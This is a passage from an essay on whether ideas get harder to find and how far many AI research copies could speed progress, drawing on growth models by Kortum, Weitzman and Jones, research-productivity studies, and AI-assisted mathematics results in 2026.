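Copying would still help, because a growing human workforce would add less able researchers as well as move on to less valuable problems. Suppose the best researcher takes the best problem, the second-best takes the next, and so on, and each result is worth the researcher's ability times the problem's value. If θ is 2 for both ability and problem value, the nth researcher's contribution is proportional to 1/n. Going from 100 people to 10,000 then raises total value by only 89%, whereas the same expansion with equally able copies multiplies it by more than ten.

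The θ of 2 is an illustration, not an estimate. Researchers also have to weigh a problem's value against its difficulty, so a problem worth 100 that takes 50 years of work should come after one worth 10 that takes a year. A famous problem may therefore stay open because it is hard, and become a good choice once models improve.

### Spreading out and using up

A large workforce works on more problems at once, and any workforce uses up good problems over time. To separate the two effects, suppose the best problem on the list is worth 100, the fourth-best 50 and the hundredth-best 10 (θ = 2). Each researcher solves one problem a year, and nobody adds to the list.

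| Average value per researcher | 10 researchers | 100 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 50 | 19 |
| Year 2 | 26 | 8 |
| Year 10 | 10 | 3 |

Nobody has used up any problems at the start of year 1, so the gap between 50 and 19 comes entirely from spreading out. The smaller group's decline from 50 to 10 comes from using up the best problems.

The larger group solves in its first year the same 100 problems that the smaller group solves in ten, so it produces the same value nine years sooner. But the smaller group can use its early results to choose later problems, and it still has time for any good problems that turn up in the meantime.

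In the equation for new knowledge, spreading researchers across problems lowers the crowding exponent λ, and using up problems lowers the knowledge exponent φ. A θ of 2 gives a λ of 0.5 even if researchers never duplicate each other's work. Estimates of λ based on the output of human workforces may already include the effect of spreading out, so forecasters who use them should not subtract it again for AI copies.

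### Kortum's search for better techniques

Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, modeled how research uses up its opportunities. In the model, researchers find new techniques at random, and each technique's quality is drawn from a fixed probability distribution. A technique counts as an invention only if it is better than the best one so far.

If researchers have already tried K techniques for making a product, the chance that the next one is the best yet is about 1/K. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) compares this with temperature records. After 1,000 days of measurements, the chance that the next day will be the hottest so far is about one in a thousand.

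Kortum developed an earlier version of the model in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994) to explain why domestic patent applications in the United States had shown little trend since the 1920s, although the number of industrial researchers had grown dramatically. All researchers in the model have ideas at the same rate and never obstruct each other, so there is neither dilution nor crowding. Even so, each researcher produces fewer inventions as the total amount of past research grows.

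Productivity can nevertheless keep growing. If quality follows a Pareto distribution, the best of K techniques has a quality proportional to K^(1/θ), and each invention improves on the last by the same percentage on average. A steady number of inventions per year then gives steady growth, but producing them requires a growing number of researchers.

In the model, a single large increase in the number of AI copies would also produce a burst of growth that fades. Suppose θ is 2, the total number of past ideas grows by 3% a year, and productivity grows by 1.5%. Copies then permanently multiply research effort by 100. In the first year, researchers have three times as many ideas as in all previous history, and productivity doubles. It rises by 32% in the second year and by about 5% in the eleventh. After 33 years, productivity is ten times as high as at the start, but growth has slowed to 1.5%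 again and will keep slowing unless the number of copies rises.

Kortum assumed that no discovery improves the ideas available to later researchers. He called this a simplification and suggested that a fuller model could let successful research shift the distribution of those ideas.

### Weitzman's combinations

Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, made the opposite assumption, that discoveries create new opportunities because researchers can combine them. He compared this to an agricultural research station crossing existing plant varieties to get new ones. He concluded that growth is limited less by the supply of potential ideas than by people's ability to turn them into something usable. If that is right, a company with many capable AI copies has more of that ability.

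The number of combinations grows very quickly. If a recipe can include or leave out each of N ingredients, there are 2^N possible recipes, about a million with 20 ingredients and a billion with 30. Most of them may be worthless. Jones repeats a question attributed to the economist George Akerlof, who asked whether most combinations are like chicken ice cream.

Jones combined the two approaches. He assumed that very good recipes are much rarer than under a Pareto distribution, so that the best of K recipes improves only with the logarithm of K. But N ingredients can form 2^N recipes, and the logarithm of 2^N is proportional to N, so the best recipe improves in proportion to the number of ingredients. If researchers add ingredients at a constant percentage rate, productivity also grows at a constant percentage rate.

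This result depends on researchers learning about an enormous number of recipes. The 21st ingredient adds about a million recipes, and the 31st adds about a billion. Researchers could manage this only by dismissing nearly all of them without trying them, which takes research judgement. In Jones's model, it also takes a growing number of researchers to keep adding ingredients, so a fixed number of copies would not sustain growth either.

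The number of valuable new ideas per year stays constant in Kortum's model, even as the number of researchers grows, but rises exponentially in Jones's. Jones points out that patents, breakthrough patents and academic papers have all increased substantially. Kortum's data, which ended around 1990, showed little growth in patents. The later increase supports Jones's model, unless inventors have become more willing to patent small improvements.

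### Chips and crops

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured research productivity in the usual way, as percentage growth per researcher. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a computer chip about every two years. Sustaining that pace took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Crop yields grew by a steady 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, while research effort rose 6- to 24-fold, depending on the crop.

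Dilution cannot explain all of this. Even if chip companies had hired the most talented researchers first, with a θ of 2, an 18-fold increase in headcount would still have raised effective research labour 4.2-fold.

Chips and crops also differ more than these figures suggest. If there is no crowding, research effort has to rise in proportion to A^(1−φ) to keep percentage growth steady, where A is chip density or crop yield. We can use this to estimate φ for each.

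| | Rise in density or yield | Rise in research effort | Implied φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 1971–2014 | 3,000,000-fold | 18-fold | 0.8 |
| Crops, 1969–2009 | 1.8-fold | 6- to 24-fold | −2 to −4 |

A φ of 0.8 means that earlier advances made chip researchers far more productive, but not enough for the same number of people to keep percentage growth steady. In crop research, each advance made the next one much harder. Both fields count as cases of falling research productivity, but only the crop figures suggest that researchers were running out of good opportunities.

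### Are markets or incentives to blame?

An article in the magazine Asterisk argues that ideas have not become harder to find, but that companies have become worse at profiting from them. It relies on the study of American patents by Fort and colleagues, which found that the average firm's ratio of patents to research spending rose by 50% after 1977, although the increase is statistically uncertain. Firms also produced three times as many breakthrough patents per dollar of research. A patent counts as a breakthrough if its wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, which suggests that others built on it.

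Over the same period, the average patent's effect on its owner's share price fell. The article attributes this to weaker competition, because less productive firms have gained market share from more productive ones. If farmers don't buy the better seeds that plant breeders develop, yields stagnate however good the research is.

This could explain some of the crop results and the slow growth of the whole economy. It is a poor explanation for chips, because density is a technical measure that kept doubling on schedule, yet maintaining that pace took 18 times as many researchers.

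Bhattacharya and Packalen (2020), in *Stagnation and Scientific Incentives*, blame scientific stagnation on the way universities reward scientists. Since the 1970s, citations have become the main measure of a scientist's success, and work on established topics is cited more than early exploration. In 1967, biologists isolated a bacterium that thrived in the hot springs of Yellowstone National Park, and few people cited their paper about it. The bacterium's heat-resistant enzyme later made it practical to automate PCR, the standard method of copying DNA. Bhattacharya and Packalen think many such ideas remain undiscovered because exploring them is bad for a scientist's career.

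AI copies have no careers, so a company could assign thousands of them to unfashionable topics. But companies train and select models by their scores, and a model that learns to pursue quick, measurable success may avoid exploration just as scientists do. Bhattacharya and Packalen show that novelty and citations are different things, but not that citations caused the slowdown. Chip engineers still needed an 18-fold increase in numbers, though their employers care little about citations.

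Economics provides a test within a single discipline. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026), in *The Life Cycle of Ideas*, sorted 300,000 economics articles published between 1950 and 2020 into 90 topics. For 62 of them, the topic's share of articles rose to a single peak and then fell. New combinations of topics kept appearing at a roughly constant rate, and the quality of papers did not seem to decline. Aghion and colleagues conclude that ideas get harder to find within a topic but not in economics as a whole.

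Their data also fit a more pessimistic interpretation. The number of authors grew by 4.7% a year, or about 25-fold over the period. If the number of new combinations per year stayed the same, each one took about 25 times as many economists by the end. That resembles Kortum's model, in which a growing number of researchers produces a constant flow of inventions. However, 90 topics allow only 4,005 pairs, so the number of new combinations could not have kept pace with the number of authors for long.

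### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is a good place to test whether the remaining problems get worse, because mathematicians list open problems in advance and can check the solutions. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, ranging from minor puzzles to questions central to a field. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom started a website to track them.

AI started with the easiest problems. Between October 2025 and February 2026, AI tools helped move about 100 of the problems into the "solved" column, mostly by finding solutions that were already in print, according to Scientific American. In January, however, a model solved one that nobody had solved before, about when certain numbers are divisible by others. The mathematician Terence Tao estimated at the time that only 1 to 2% of open problems were simple enough for AI to solve with little help, according to The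 Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*. In an interview with Wong, in *The Edge of Mathematics*, Tao described a small core of important problems and a long tail of obscure ones, and said AI was solving the easiest of the obscure ones.

More important problems soon followed. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* calls this the first historically significant proof by an AI model. In October, OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that on November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with help from internal Claude models. On December 2, Anthropic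 posted a five-page counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces.

The problems that AI solved became more valuable during 2026, even as the supply of AI labour grew. But the models were also improving quickly, which let them solve harder and more valuable problems. The year's results therefore don't show what would happen if a company only added copies of the same model.

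Epoch AI, a research group, came closer to testing that. It had Thomas Bloom choose 68 unsolved Erdős problems that he considered difficult and important. Epoch AI says a solution to any of them had to be worthy of a high-level journal. Its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two in a first run costing about $20,000. After further attempts with larger budgets, the model had solved five at a total cost of more than $220,000, or 2.5 times as many solutions for about 11 times the money.

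Each successful attempt cost between $47 and $1,384, so most of the money went to failed attempts. The comparison is rough, because Epoch AI varied the set-up and spent part of the extra money on problems the model had already solved. The model also had to write every proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, and writing a proof in Lean can be much harder than finding the argument. OpenAI's proof about unit distances is 18 pages long, but a Lean version took 1.2 million lines.

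Many valuable problems remained on the list, but the model could solve few of them. A company with thousands more copies would have had to keep paying for failed attempts or turn to easier, less important problems. A better model could make the harder problems worth trying again.

Additional effort has also brought small gains in the search for unusual elliptic curves. These curves have equations of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, and a curve's rank measures how plentiful its rational solutions are. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the record rose from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November 2026. One participant estimated that he and others had searched about 10^19 curves, often with AI's help. They found thousands with a rank of at least 30 but only three with a rank of at least 32. If curves become rarer at the same rate at the next step, finding one of rank 33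 could take hundreds of times as much searching.

All the record curves came from a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies developed in 2006, so the search is much like making more and more draws from one distribution, as in Kortum's model. The distribution improved somewhat after August, when Samuel Li, an engineer and amateur number theorist, found several new surfaces to search. But nobody, human or AI, seems to have a new idea about the deeper question of whether ranks have an upper limit.

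### Did value fall, or only attention?

In November 2026 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote about a new AI-assisted result on quantum interactive proofs. It would have been one of the top results of 2025, but within days he had almost forgotten it. The theorem was as true and useful as it would have been a year earlier, but more results were competing for attention.

Attention is scarce because people still have to read proofs to learn from them. According to *Mathslopapocalypse* (Grossman, 2026), the collection that OpenAI released on October 6 contained 722 papers on 372 open problems. A mathematician in an obscure field once told Grossman that only 20 or 30 people in the world could understand her work. A group that small could not absorb hundreds of new papers quickly, however good they were.

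A theorem that nobody reads does little for human understanding, so a loss of attention can make it less valuable. The loss is smaller if other AI systems can find the theorem and use it in their own proofs. Some of the change affects only mathematicians' rewards. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he has stopped trying because he sees no point now that AI can solve them. Solving one may bring him less satisfaction or credit, but the answer is just as useful to mathematics.

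The best evidence that a result has lasting value is that later work uses it. Within days of the unit distance proof, mathematicians used related techniques to solve other important problems, and four of them, including Thomas Bloom, later disproved a version of another long-standing Erdős conjecture. Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, used ChatGPT to solve a 60-year-old Erdős problem. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, experts think the method may have further uses. Most of the results from the autumn of 2026 are too recent to judge this way.

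### Finding and creating good problems

Better research judgement would help a company choose the best problems on an existing list, but the company would then run out of them sooner. If θ is 2, problems chosen at random are worth a tenth as much on average as the top 1%, but their average value doesn't fall as the workforce grows. Recruiters face the same trade-off when choosing candidates.

To escape the decline, researchers have to add good problems to the list. Suppose a field has 100 good problems, and each solution leads to m new ones of the same quality on average. If m is 0.5, researchers will solve 200 problems before they run out. If m is 0.9, they will solve 1,000. If m is 1 or more, the problems may never run out. With more copies, researchers get through the list faster, but m doesn't change, so copying affects only how soon the problems run out, if they do.

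One solution can also remove several problems. The proof of local smoothing settled two other conjectures, including the Kakeya conjecture about how little space is needed to turn a needle around. A proof that introduces a new method is more likely to lead to new problems than one that only extends a search, as with the elliptic curves.

Better judgement could raise m by steering researchers towards questions whose answers prove useful. Current models seem to be weaker at choosing questions than at designing studies to answer them. They may also be slow to improve at choosing, because the value of a question can take decades to become clear. A model trained on citations in the 1970s would have had little basis for recommending the study of bacteria in hot springs, one of which later supplied the heat-stable enzyme used to copy DNA in PCR.
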